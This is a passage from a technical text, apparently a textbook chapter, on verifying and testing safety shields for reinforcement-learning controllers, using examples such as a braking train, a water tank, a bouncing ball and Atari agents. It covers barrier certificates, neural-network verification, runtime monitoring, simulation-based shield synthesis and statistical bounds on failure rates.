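For the train, the distance left over after braking, $h = e - x - v^2/(2b)$, works as a certificate. An acceleration $u$ changes $h$ at the rate $-v(1 + u/b)$. With $\alpha(h) = \lambda h$, the shield permits $u$ if $v(1 + u/b) \le \lambda h$. At 20 m/s, accelerating at 1 m/s² lowers $h$ by 30 metres per second, so the shield permits this only if $h \ge 30/\lambda$.

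The choice of $\lambda$ can make this shield much too strict. With $\lambda = 0.2$ per second, it permits full acceleration only from 250 metres, although the exact guard needs 130.75. With $\lambda = 1$, it needs only 130 metres, which is unsafe for a controller that decides once per second. A train that accelerates for a full second from 130 metres then has 0.75 metres less than it needs to brake. The certificate is valid, but its last condition must hold at every instant, and the shield checks it only at the start of each second. Engineers need a margin or a separate proof to cover the time between checks.

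### What a neural-network verifier proves

A trained agent may need no shield in states where engineers can prove that it acts safely. A neural-network verifier takes a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ that describes unwanted outputs. It searches for an input $s$ with $P(s)$ and $Q(N(s))$. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the network behaves correctly on every input that satisfies $P$. SAT comes with an input that triggers an unwanted output. The problem is NP-complete, so the search can take a very long time for large networks.

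In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs on which it would steer into a wall. They found no agent that was safe on every input among the hundreds they analysed.

They then used the verifier to decide where a shield is needed. A sampling program first splits the input space into regions that look safe or unsafe. Marabou, a neural-network verifier, checks each region that looks safe, and any region where it finds a counterexample is treated as unsafe. The shield runs only in the unsafe regions. This matters because running it at every step had an overhead of 31 to 40 times, although it changed at most 11 percent of the actions.

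An UNSAT answer covers only single decisions on inputs in $P$. If $Q$ means "turns left although a wall is on the left", the answer rules out that mistake, but the robot may still trap itself through a sequence of individually acceptable turns. The guarantee also depends on the input describing the world correctly.

A dL proof can extend a guarantee about single decisions to whole runs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this by proving that a system with a concrete neural network refines an abstract hybrid program, which means that the network only does things the proved program could also do. For the train, $P$ would be "the invariant holds and the guard fails", and $Q$ would be "the network accelerates". If the verifier returns UNSAT, every decision the network makes preserves the invariant, and the train stays safe for an unlimited time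 without a shield.

### Checking a neural certificate while the system runs

The certificate can be a neural network trained together with the agent. Training only makes the three barrier conditions likely to hold, so someone has to verify them. Verifying them for the whole state space takes the exponential amount of computation described earlier.

Henzinger and colleagues check the certificate only on a region that contains every state the system could reach in the near future. Their monitor computes this region at each observation, and a verifier then tests the certificate conditions on it. Their networks are piecewise linear, so the verifier can treat each linear piece separately. If the conditions fail anywhere in the region, the monitor raises a warning and a fail-safe can take over.

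Their soundness theorem has two timing conditions. If the fail-safe needs $H$ seconds and the monitor observes the system every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the monitor must finish each check in less than $\varepsilon$ seconds and look $H + 2\varepsilon$ seconds ahead. The extra $2\varepsilon$ covers one interval while the monitor computes and another before the next result arrives. Our train needs 10 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a monitor that observes it every 0.1 seconds must look 10.2 seconds ahead.

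The theorem guarantees a warning in time, but the fail-safe needs its own proof. Looking further ahead also enlarges the region, which leads to more false alarms. Because the certificate may be wrong in places the system hasn't visited yet, engineers only learn during operation how often the fail-safe has to interrupt the agent.

### Proving a certificate with SMT solvers and Lean

If a certificate is given by a formula, engineers can try to prove in advance that its conditions hold for all states. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the certificate and a control policy, and other programs check both. The first check uses SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution. The solver searches for a state that violates a condition. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds.

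One of their examples has two state variables, an initial region of radius 0.6 around the origin and an unsafe disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed $h = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive inside the unit circle, and a policy for the two control inputs. This leaves four conditions to prove:

- The policy respects the limits on the inputs. The solver cvc5 proved this.
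- $h \ge 0$ in the initial region. The smallest value there is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$, and the solver Z3 proved the condition.
- $h < 0$ in the unsafe disc. Every point of the disc is at least 1.8 from the origin, and Z3 proved this condition too.
- $h$ increases wherever $h = 0$, so that the system turns back at the circle. The formula for its rate of change contains a cosine, and cvc5 reached its limit of 30 seconds without an answer.

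A language model wrote the proof of the last condition in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle/HOL, and its third attempt passed. The proof shows that the rate of change is at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

Another solver, dReal, can handle functions like the cosine by allowing a small tolerance $\delta$, but it needs finite bounds on the variables, which this example lacks. The answer "$\delta$-sat" means a slightly weakened version of the problem has a solution, so the violation may be real or only a near miss. Cao and colleagues count this answer as undecided and pass the condition on to Lean.

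Their system verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems. SMT solvers alone left 22 of those 81 unresolved. For the other 24 problems, the search found no certificate it could prove, which doesn't show that those systems are unsafe.

The language model can't weaken the claim, because it is allowed to write only the body of a proof, and an automatic audit rejects placeholders and unapproved axioms. Users still have to trust the SMT solvers for the conditions that Lean didn't check, and they have to read the definitions. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, warn that Lean checks theorems but gives no guarantee about definitions, and that a slight change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable.

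A proved certificate is also not a complete shield. Cao and colleagues verify $h$ for one policy. That policy can serve as a fallback, but the proof doesn't establish which of the agent's other actions are safe.

### From the proof to the running code

The proofs so far use real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose a train 100 kilometres from the origin of its coordinates stores its position as a 32-bit floating-point number. Neighbouring values at that size are almost 8 millimetres apart. If the train moves forward at 3 centimetres per second and the software adds 3 millimetres every tenth of a second, each addition rounds back to the old value. The stored position never changes, so the shield never brakes the train. A sound implementation calculates an interval that is certain to contain the true value and checks the guard at the interval's least favourable end, which makes the shield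 slightly less permissive.

Timing errors can do more damage. The guard in the braking example is valid only if a new command arrives within one second. Suppose the train accelerates with 131 metres left, which the guard permits, but the next command takes 1.5 seconds. The train covers 31.1 metres, reaches 21.5 m/s and then needs 115.6 metres to stop, so it passes $e$ by almost 16 metres. The limit $T$ must cover the worst-case time to read the sensors, run the agent and the shield, and get a response from the brakes. Feng and colleagues report that shielding added at most 15 percent to training time, but that total doesn't limit the delay of any single decision.

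The program must also match the proved controller. The dL model leaves open choices that must be fixed in machine code, so a programmer who translates the model by hand may introduce errors that the proof can't reveal. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this manual step with a pipeline that uses three theorem provers to turn a proved dL model into an executable program. According to the paper, the safety results carry over from real numbers to machine arithmetic and from open choices to machine code. The resulting controller and monitors were tested on commodity robots.

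The pipeline's proof depends on the correctness of the prover that accepted the original model. Doll and Shames note that KeYmaera X relies on external tools such as Mathematica and SMT solvers. To reduce this kind of dependence, the VeriPhy team cross-verified KeYmaera X in Isabelle/HOL, and *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a verified checker for the proofs that KeYmaera X exports.

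After verified compilation, the remaining question is whether the physical system matches the model. VeriPhy's monitors check this at runtime, but as in the example of the worn brakes, the measurements may reveal a mismatch too late. The time limit $T$ is also part of the model, so engineers still have to establish on the actual hardware that the processor and the brakes meet it.

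## What simulation runs can show

Many shields have no proof like those in the previous section, because the system is too complicated or the computation takes too long. For these shields, engineers rely on a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and action, drawing random numbers where the outcome is uncertain.

Researchers use simulators in three ways. They build a shield from simulated steps when they can't calculate exactly what the environment might do. They search for a run that violates the specification, since one violation proves that something is wrong. And they run the shielded agent many times to estimate how often it fails. A search that finds no violation and a sample of runs without failures look alike in a results table, but only the sample supports a statement about probability.

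### Building a shield from simulated steps

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) build shields for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. Their main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. The player can try to hit the ball ten times a second, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres above the floor. The ball loses between 3 and 15 percent of its speed at each bounce. It counts as dead, which violates the specification, when it is at most 1 centimetre above the floor and moving no faster than 1 metre per second.

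In the bouncing-ball example, a grid divides the ball's heights and velocities into cells, which makes the safety game finite. The solver needs to know which cells the ball can reach from each cell after each action. No algorithm can decide this for all systems of this kind, so simulation is used to approximate the answer. Each run simulates a tenth of a second of motion from one of several evenly spaced points in a cell, and the cell where it ends is recorded. Using 2 points per dimension gives 4 starting points in each cell, and using 4 gives 16. Where the outcome is random, the runs can simulate the worst case, such as the bounce in which the ball loses the most speed.

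Unlike reachability analysis, this method can miss cells that the ball could reach, and the shield may then permit actions that it should block. To measure the error, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states and checked whether the method had recorded the ball's next cell. With 3 points per dimension and cells of width 1 or less, it had done so in more than 99 percent of cases. A two-minute game has 1,200 decisions, so an error rate just below 1 percent could mean almost 12 moves into unrecorded cells per game. Most of these moves probably do no harm, because neighbouring cells usually permit the same actions.

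Each shield was then tested for a million games with an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent may have learned to act safely and would challenge the shield less.

| Cell width | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 2 minutes | test found an unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 4, 8 or 16 points per dimension | 2 to 11 minutes | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 points per dimension | 17 to 57 minutes | no unsafe run |
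| 0.01 | reachability analysis, time step 0.002 | 24.5 hours | start state considered unsafe |
| 0.01 | reachability analysis, time step 0.001 | 41 hours | safe by construction |

For the settings where no run was unsafe, the paper estimates with 99 percent confidence that the probability of a game being safe is between 99.9999 and 100 percent.

On the finer grid, sampling with 4 points per dimension took 19 minutes, while reachability analysis took 41 hours. On the coarser grid, reachability analysis could not prove that a safe strategy exists. Where both methods produced a shield, the shields largely agreed, though the one from reachability analysis was slightly stricter. Brorholt and colleagues note that the ball's motion is linear, which favours reachability analysis, so the gap may be wider for other systems.

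Another test system is a circuit that raises a voltage from 10 to 15 volts. On the coarsest grid, sampling 2 points per dimension gave a shield that passed every test run. With 3 or 4 points, the solver found more transitions and classified the start state as unsafe, which means that no safe strategy exists on that grid. The solver therefore produced the first shield only because the sampling missed some transitions. That shield may still be safe, because a coarse grid allows combinations of transitions that can't occur in the real circuit. But the test runs are the only evidence that it is, since the safety game doesn't support that conclusion.

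*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into an automatic tool. For the ball, the tool solved a game with 1,430,000 cells in 218 seconds and compressed the shield into 2,972 regions. The 2023 version covered random influences systematically, but someone had to program this for each model. The tool instead draws random outcomes and lets the user choose how many times to repeat each simulation. *UPPAAL COSHY* acknowledges that this can miss corner cases, and it uses 20 repetitions for the two models with the most randomness. An outcome with a probability of 1 percent has a $0.99^{20} \approx 82$ percent chance of not appearing in 20 draws. It may appear in draws from other points in the cell, but the safety game is supposed to include even the rarest outcome.

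Users of the tool also have to decide whether to count leaving the grid as safe. In the ball example, doing so gives a more permissive shield. The solver then treats a ball that is too fast for the grid as safe forever, although the ball will slow down and may return to the grid in a state from which the shield can't keep it safe.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a shielded agent violates its specification with an unknown probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound with 95 percent confidence is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

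$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of $n$ independent runs fails, $3/n$ is an upper bound on the true failure rate with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, the probability of at least one failure in those runs would have been more than 95 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is $4.6/n$.

| Clean runs | Upper bound with 95% confidence | Upper bound with 99% confidence |
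|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 4.6 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 4.6 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 4.6 in a million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million |

So nobody can claim a failure rate below one in a million, with 95 percent confidence, without about three million clean runs.

Published figures sometimes don't fit this arithmetic. Brorholt and colleagues give a safety probability of 99.9999 percent for the ball, but a million clean games support only 99.9995 percent with 99 percent confidence, the figure they give for their other systems. Supporting the higher figure with the same confidence would take about five million games. With one million, the confidence in it is only 63 percent. In the *UPPAAL COSHY* paper, the caption of the results table understates safety as 99.47 percent, apparently because a digit is missing. None of the 10,000 runs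 was unsafe, and the tool correctly reports a failure rate of at most 0.00053, which means at least 99.947 percent safe.

Even a small failure rate matters over a long time. A year of continuous play contains about 263,000 two-minute games. At five failures per million games, there would be 1.3 failures a year on average.

The count of failure-free runs has to restart whenever engineers change the shield, because the earlier runs tested a different one. Testing many shields and choosing one that passes also weakens the evidence. A shield whose failure rate is exactly $3/n$ has a 5 percent chance of completing $n$ runs without a failure, so someone who tests twenty such shields can expect one to pass.

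### What the bound covers

The bound applies only to runs like the ones in the test. For the ball, each run starts with the ball at rest at a height of 7 to 10 metres, lasts two minutes, and uses an agent that acts at random. These runs can't reveal a fault that takes ten minutes to develop. They also give little evidence about starts outside that height range, unless runs from the tested starts often pass through the same states.

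Whether simulation runs reveal a fault depends most on the choice of agent. Suppose a typo in the water tank's threshold makes the shield let the valve close at level 3 instead of 4. An agent that has learned to keep the tank half full never closes the valve at level 3, so three million runs could fail to reveal the error. A tester who closes the valve at level 3 on purpose needs far fewer. If the tank then runs dry with probability 1/8, as in the earlier example with random water levels, 23 attempts have a better than 95 percent chance of exposing the error, because $(7/8)^{23}$ is below 0.05.

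A shield is supposed to work for every agent. Runs with one agent can't show that it does, however many there are, because a bound on one agent's failure rate doesn't apply to another. An agent that acts at random tries more things than a trained one, but it doesn't deliberately seek violations. If a violation requires one particular sequence of 20 choices between two actions, a random agent produces that sequence about once in a million attempts.

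Engineers can test a shield by training an agent to cause violations, rewarding it for each one while the shield is active. If the agent succeeds, the shield has a fault or the simulator doesn't conform to the model. If it fails, the shield may be sound or the agent may have learned badly, and no formula converts its failure into a probability. For a small finite model, engineers don't need to train such an agent, because a model checker can compute the worst policy exactly.

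### Searching for violations

Testers can also search for the situations in which an agent is most likely to fail. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) did this for agents that play Super Mario Bros. Their program tries sequences of actions until one completes the task, backtracking whenever it reaches an unsafe state. Along the successful path, it marks boundary states, where the agent can still survive but one wrong action makes failure certain. The tests then place the agent in these states and in states a few steps before and after them. Further tests force the agent to take every combination of a few actions just before each boundary state.

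Because outcomes are random, the program repeats each action. To see an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$, it needs $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ repetitions. That is 22 for $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, and three million, as before, for $p = 10^{-6}$ and $c = 0.95$.

Boundary states are also where a shield has to intervene. Engineers can read them directly from the computed winning region. In the water tank, they include level 4 with the valve open and level 93 with the valve closed. If a solver error has made the region too large, its edge contains states from which no strategy can guarantee safety, and tests that start there should fail quickly.

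Fuzzers automate the search for bad starting conditions. They generate and run large numbers of test cases, and often create new ones by changing those that looked promising. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with purely random testing, with twelve hours for each method on each task. The tasks were to drive an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), walk a two-legged robot over rough ground (BipedalWalker), and drive through traffic in the CARLA simulator. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes each method found.

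| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it spends no time choosing tests and can run more of them. In CARLA, where a test case has 66 variables, it fell to fourth place. The CARLA results also varied widely between repetitions. For MDPFuzz, the standard deviation was 55 percent of the average. A "crash" in MountainCar means that the car did not reach the top in time, and in CARLA the term includes late arrivals as well as collisions.

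The methods found crashes from largely different starting conditions, so one fuzzer might find a violation even if another finds none. The share of a fuzzer's tests that end in a crash also isn't a failure rate. In CARLA, about 15 percent of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 7 percent for random testing, because MDPFuzz concentrates on difficult starts. Only random tests can estimate the failure rate. Random testing completed 2,377 CARLA runs in twelve hours, so three million runs would take about 21 months at that speed.

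Some test cases are impossible for any agent, for example if a car starts too close to an obstacle to brake in time. Kang and colleagues therefore count a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completes the same test. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) use a similar filter in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*. They run each candidate test with several policies, discard it if no policy passes, and prefer tests that most policies fail.

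This filter could hide a shield's most important failures. If a run starts in the computed winning region and ends in a violation, the shield or its model is wrong, even if every other agent also fails from the same start state. A start state from which every agent fails may be one the solver should have removed from the winning region.

All of these tools test agents without shields, and nobody seems to have published a fuzzer for shields. Adapting an existing fuzzer should not be hard, since many need only a simulator and a way to set the starting conditions.

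### Violation counts in published experiments

Papers on shields usually report how many violations occurred with and without the shield. The review by Könighofer and colleagues contains two such experiments with delivery drones. In one, the agent must avoid buildings and a second drone, which the shield assumes is trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, agents without the shield collided many times before they learned to avoid collisions. Agents with the shield never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time.

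The shield in this experiment is meant to guarantee that no collision ever happens, so a single collision would have refuted the guarantee. But the runs test it only against the manoeuvres that the second drone flew in the simulator.

The other experiment, described earlier, included wind and used risk limits of 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest route through a narrow gap between buildings. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a limit of 0.00, it flew all the way around them.

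The crash counts can't confirm that the shield enforces these limits correctly, because the shield's calculation assumes that the agent follows the safest policy after each action, and the agent doesn't have to. A more direct test would place the drone in a chosen state, execute one permitted action, and follow the safest policy for the remaining steps. If the true risk is 5 percent, 10,000 repetitions would measure it to within about half a percentage point.

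A low count of safety violations may also mean that the task is easy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a task called Evade, in which the shield blocks actions that have only a very small chance of causing a collision. Agents without the shield took these actions and rarely collided. In such a task, a shield that did nothing would also have a low violation count.

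The number of violations in a simulation run measures the combined behavior of the agent and the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that when the shield was removed after training, agents that had trained with it violated the specification more often than agents that had trained without it, because the shielded agents had never learned which actions were unsafe. Readers of a violation count therefore need to know whether the shield was still active.

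The timing of violations also matters. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) reports the total number during training separately from the average per episode afterwards. The agent keeps changing during training, so the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply to those runs. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) avoids this problem by freezing the agent after every 1,000 training episodes and testing it for another 1,000, and it repeats the whole experiment 30 times. If a frozen agent completes its 1,000 test episodes without a violation, its failure rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. These tests also switch off random exploration, so they challenge the shield less than tests with a random agent would.

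### Looking ahead in Atari games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) tested shields on a much more varied set of tasks. They wrote 42 safety properties (43 in the longer preprint) for 31 games, such as not losing a life or not letting a gun overheat. Every agent violated 24 of these properties, and only four properties held for every agent.

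The games are deterministic, and the study varies how long the game idles before the agent takes over, with 30 possible starts. If a fixed agent doesn't randomise, each start leads to exactly one run, so 30 runs are enough to determine whether it satisfies a property under these conditions, without a confidence level.

Before each move, the shield runs the game's emulator ahead for a few steps and tries every sequence of actions, rather than using a precomputed winning region. It then picks the action that the agent rates highest among those whose continuations are all safe. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 18 possible actions, three steps require 5,832 sequences and five require almost 1.9 million.

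Looking ahead made every agent satisfy the properties that Giacobbe and colleagues call shallow, meaning that a violation always results from actions in the ten frames before it. In the game Assault, for example, the agent can prevent overheating at the last moment by not firing. The shield also made the agents satisfy, from every start, some difficult properties that they had already satisfied from most starts.

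A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can't prevent a violation that becomes inevitable long before it happens. In the game Bowling, one property forbids missing all the pins, but the ball passes the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. The shield can't detect the violation when the agent releases the ball, and by the time it can, no action will prevent it.

### Testing a shield in the simulator it came from

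The Atari shield predicts the future with the same emulator the agent plays in. Its predictions are therefore always right, and the experiment can't show how well the shield would work with an imperfect model.

Most other experiments on shields are similarly circular. Brorholt and colleagues compute the ball's shield from simulated steps and test it with the same equations of motion. Pranger and Könighofer's MiniGridSafe library generates the shield's model from the definition of the environment in which the agent then trains. If the definition leaves something out, the model does too, and the tests can't detect the omission.

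The real outflow of the water tank with the second shower exceeds the model's limit. If the engineers write a simulator with the same limit they used for the shield, a correct shield will pass every simulated run, even though the real tank can run dry.

Circular tests can still expose errors made between the model and the running shield. The unsafe run on the coarser grid revealed that 2 sample points per dimension were too few. Tests in MiniGridSafe could expose a bug in the program that generates the model, or an observer that mixes up two coordinates. They would also reveal the reversed risk formula described earlier, because the resulting shield would cause crashes at once. Certificates miss all three errors. Testing in a simulator that matches the model exactly can even help check the software, because any violation of an absolute guarantee must then come from a programming error or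 an approximation.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a less circular test. Its shield looks ahead using a world model, a neural network trained to predict how the game continues, while the agent plays in the real emulator. If the network predicts wrongly, the agent can lose a life, which shows up in the results. The test still can't reveal differences between the emulator and another environment, but for an Atari game the emulator is the environment that matters.

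For a physical system, engineers can reduce the circularity with an independent simulator. A different team should write it, preferably from different sources, because two teams that copy the outflow limit from the same data sheet will also copy any error in it. For the tank, the second simulator could track the exact water level instead of one-litre bands, add noise to the gauge, and draw the outflow from meter readings. Engineers should also record every step that the shield's model rules out, even if no violation follows. Such steps are usually more common than violations, so engineers can detect a disagreement between the shield's model and the simulator sooner.

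### Interventions and planted faults

Engineers learn little about a shield from runs in which it never intervened, so they also need to know how often it did. Suppose 10,000 runs all end without an accident, but the shield changed the agent's action only 50 times. The failure rate per run is then below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the interventions are roughly independent, their failure rate could still be as high as $3/50 = 6$ percent. An agent that depended on the shield more often might have many more accidents.

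The intervention rate depends on both the agent and how the shield chooses replacement actions. In a car-following task, Brorholt and colleagues compared several ways to choose among the safe actions for an agent that had trained without the shield. With a random choice, the shield intervened 13.5 times on average. Optimising the choice to reduce interventions lowered the number to 11.4, while optimising it for the lowest driving cost raised it to 17.4. All these variants use the same safety rules, so a lower rate doesn't mean that the shield is better or the task safer.

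A high intervention rate may also mean that the shield blocks safe actions. Engineers can check this in a simulator by saving the state at each intervention and later executing the blocked action from there. If some continuation leads to a violation that the agent can't prevent, the intervention was justified. For an absolute guarantee, the search for such a continuation has to include the environment's worst responses, since a blocked action may turn out well in most runs and still be unsafe.

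Engineers can also measure how good a test is by planting faults in the shield. For the water tank, they could lower the closing threshold from 4 to 3, raise the opening threshold from 93 to 94, delay each command by a second, or switch the shield off. They then run the same test on each faulty version. If the test passes a shield that lets the valve close at level 3, a pass is weak evidence that the original shield is correct. A test that uses only the agent that keeps the tank half full would pass all four faulty versions, so it needs another agent.

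In the ball experiment, a million games with a random agent exposed an unintended fault in the shield computed from 2 points per dimension on the coarser grid. This is some evidence that the test would catch similar faults in the other shields, though it might miss subtler ones.

Planted faults cover only the kinds of error somebody has thought of. Engineers who believe the outflow never exceeds 1 litre per second will probably not test the shield with a faster outflow.

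## Whether the environment model fits the environment

If a simulator uses the same outflow limit as the shield's model, no simulation can reveal that the limit is wrong, so somebody has to measure the real tank. A single observation can contradict a worst-case model, like the tank's, because the model lists everything that can happen after each action. A probabilistic model, like the drone's, also gives the probability of each outcome, so a single observation seldom contradicts it.

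### Testing a worst-case model

A conformance test compares a record of the real system with the model one step at a time. For each recorded state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, a program checks whether $s'$ is in $T(s,a)$, the set of successors that the model allows. One step outside this set refutes the model, however many other steps conform. For example, if the gauge falls from band 4 to band 2 in a second while the valve is closed, either more than 1 litre has left the tank or the gauge is faulty.

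A record in which every step fits doesn't prove the model correct, because the agent may never have tried some action in some state and rare outcomes may not have occurred yet. By the $3/n$ bound, a million fitting one-second steps limit the rate of steps that the model excludes to 3 in a million with 95 percent confidence. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so there could still be about 95 such steps a year. The bound also assumes that steps are independent, which consecutive seconds in a water tank are not. Counting days is safer, but a hundred days without an excluded step only show, with the same confidence, that at most about 3 percent of days contain one.

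Engineers learn more by provoking the worst case, for example by opening every tap in the house and measuring the outflow for a minute. This works because the model has a single outflow limit for all levels, so a measurement at level 60 also counts as evidence for level 4. But applying one limit to all levels needs a physical justification. If gravity drives the outflow, a full tank empties faster than a nearly empty one, so the test should start with a full tank.

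The test should also use the most precise readings available. With the valve closed and an outflow of 1.05 litres per second, the level usually falls by one band per second, which the model allows, and skips a band only about once in 20 seconds. If the gauge is accurate enough, its raw readings would show the excess outflow in the first second.

If the record shows no inflow above 1.6 litres per second, engineers could lower the model's limit from 2 to 1.6 so that the shield blocks fewer actions, but their only evidence for the new limit would be that nobody has seen a faster inflow yet.

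### Measuring one probability

Suppose engineers want to know the probability $p$ that wind pushes the drone off course in one step. They record $n$ steps, and the wind pushes the drone off course in $k$ of them. The natural estimate is $k/n$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an estimate is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(|k/n - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

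For 99 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.01. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.63}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The margin is about ±0.05 with 1,000 samples and about ±0.005 with 100,000, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

This formula is simple, but it gives a wider range than necessary when the probability is small. If the wind pushed the drone off course in 50 of 1,000 steps, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range from 0 to about 10 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which finds the plausible values of $p$ directly from the binomial distribution. For the same data, it runs from about 3.4 to 7.1 percent.

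Both methods assume that the samples are independent and that $p$ is the same for all of them. A thousand steps recorded on a calm day give a narrow interval that applies only to calm days. Engineers can check whether $p$ is constant by estimating it separately for each day or season. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the model needs to include the weather in its state or use an interval wide enough to cover $p$ in the worst weather.

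### Transitions nobody has seen

If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 samples, the 99 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability still extends to 0.53 percent. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible.

Without further assumptions, an environment model estimated from samples has to allow every action to lead to every state, including one where the drone has crashed. With 1,000 samples per action, the model allows a crash probability of up to 0.53 percent per step, or 41 percent over 100 steps. Under this model, no shield could meet a risk limit of 5 percent, even if the real drone can't crash at all.

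One approach is to assume that engineers know the transition graph, so they can list which transitions are possible but not how probable each one is. This list is a worst-case model, so a conformance test can show that it is wrong but can't prove that it is correct.

The other way is to assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. If the lower ends of the intervals for all observed outcomes add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, any other outcome would have a probability below $p_{\min}$, which the assumption rules out. For an action that has always had the same result, ruling out other outcomes takes 104 samples if $p_{\min}$ is 0.05 and about 5,300 if it is 0.001, again with 99 percent confidence.

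The same data can't be used to check $p_{\min}$, the assumed lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities. A transition with a probability of one in a million would violate a $p_{\min}$ of 0.001, but there is a 98 percent chance that it would not appear in 20,000 samples. When the environment is a computer game, engineers can find the smallest probability in the source code. For a physical system, $p_{\min}$ is little more than a guess, and the rare outcomes it excludes may be the ones that cause accidents.

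### Dividing the confidence over many transitions

The shield's guarantee depends on every interval in the model containing its true value. If each of the $\psi$ intervals has a probability of at most $\tau$ of missing its true value, the probability that at least one misses is at most $\psi\tau$. For an overall confidence of 95 percent, engineers can therefore set $\tau = 0.05/\psi$.

One gridworld in the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has 225 states and five actions. If the graph is unknown, there are $225^2 \cdot 5 = 253{,}125$ possible transitions, so $\tau$ is about $2 \cdot 10^{-7}$. Because Hoeffding's formula depends on $\tau$ only through a logarithm, the margin with 1,000 samples grows only from ±0.043 for a single interval to ±0.09. The number of samples is a bigger problem, because engineers need 1,000 for each of the 1,125 pairs of state and action.

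The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities. The risk limit is the highest allowed probability that a run ends in a violation if the intervals contain the true values. The confidence is the probability that the procedure produces such intervals. With a risk limit of 5 percent and a confidence of 95 percent, the probability that a run ends in a violation can be as high as 10 percent. Repeating the run many times reduces the uncertainty from chance within each run, but not the uncertainty about the intervals, because every run uses the same intervals, which may be wrong.

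### What happened to shields built on point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on three tasks, each in two versions. With this shield, the agent divides a risk budget among the possible next states. In media streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer filled. One version limits how many times it may use its fast connection, and the other requires it to keep a danger level low. In the gridworld, the agent collects rewards while avoiding bombs in one version. In the other, it has to reach a medic within ten steps of touching a bomb and stay there for another step. In Pacman, the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost, and in the slippery version one move in ten goes wrong.

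| Task | States the shield tracks | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, limited fast connection | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Gridworld, avoid bombs | 225 | 0.5 |
| Gridworld, reach a medic | 4,950 | 0.99 |
| Pacman | 4,624 | 0.95 |
| Slippery Pacman | 4,624 | 0.5 |

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and another used point estimates, which treat the observed frequency $k/n$ as exact. The other two used intervals with an overall confidence of 95 percent, one with a known graph and the other with a known $p_{\min}$.

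With small and moderate sample sizes, the point-estimate shield often failed to reach the required probability of safety, although its agents earned high rewards. Both interval shields met the requirement whenever they could be built. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet it. More data made the interval shields less strict, and their agents' rewards approached those earned with the shield that used the true probabilities.

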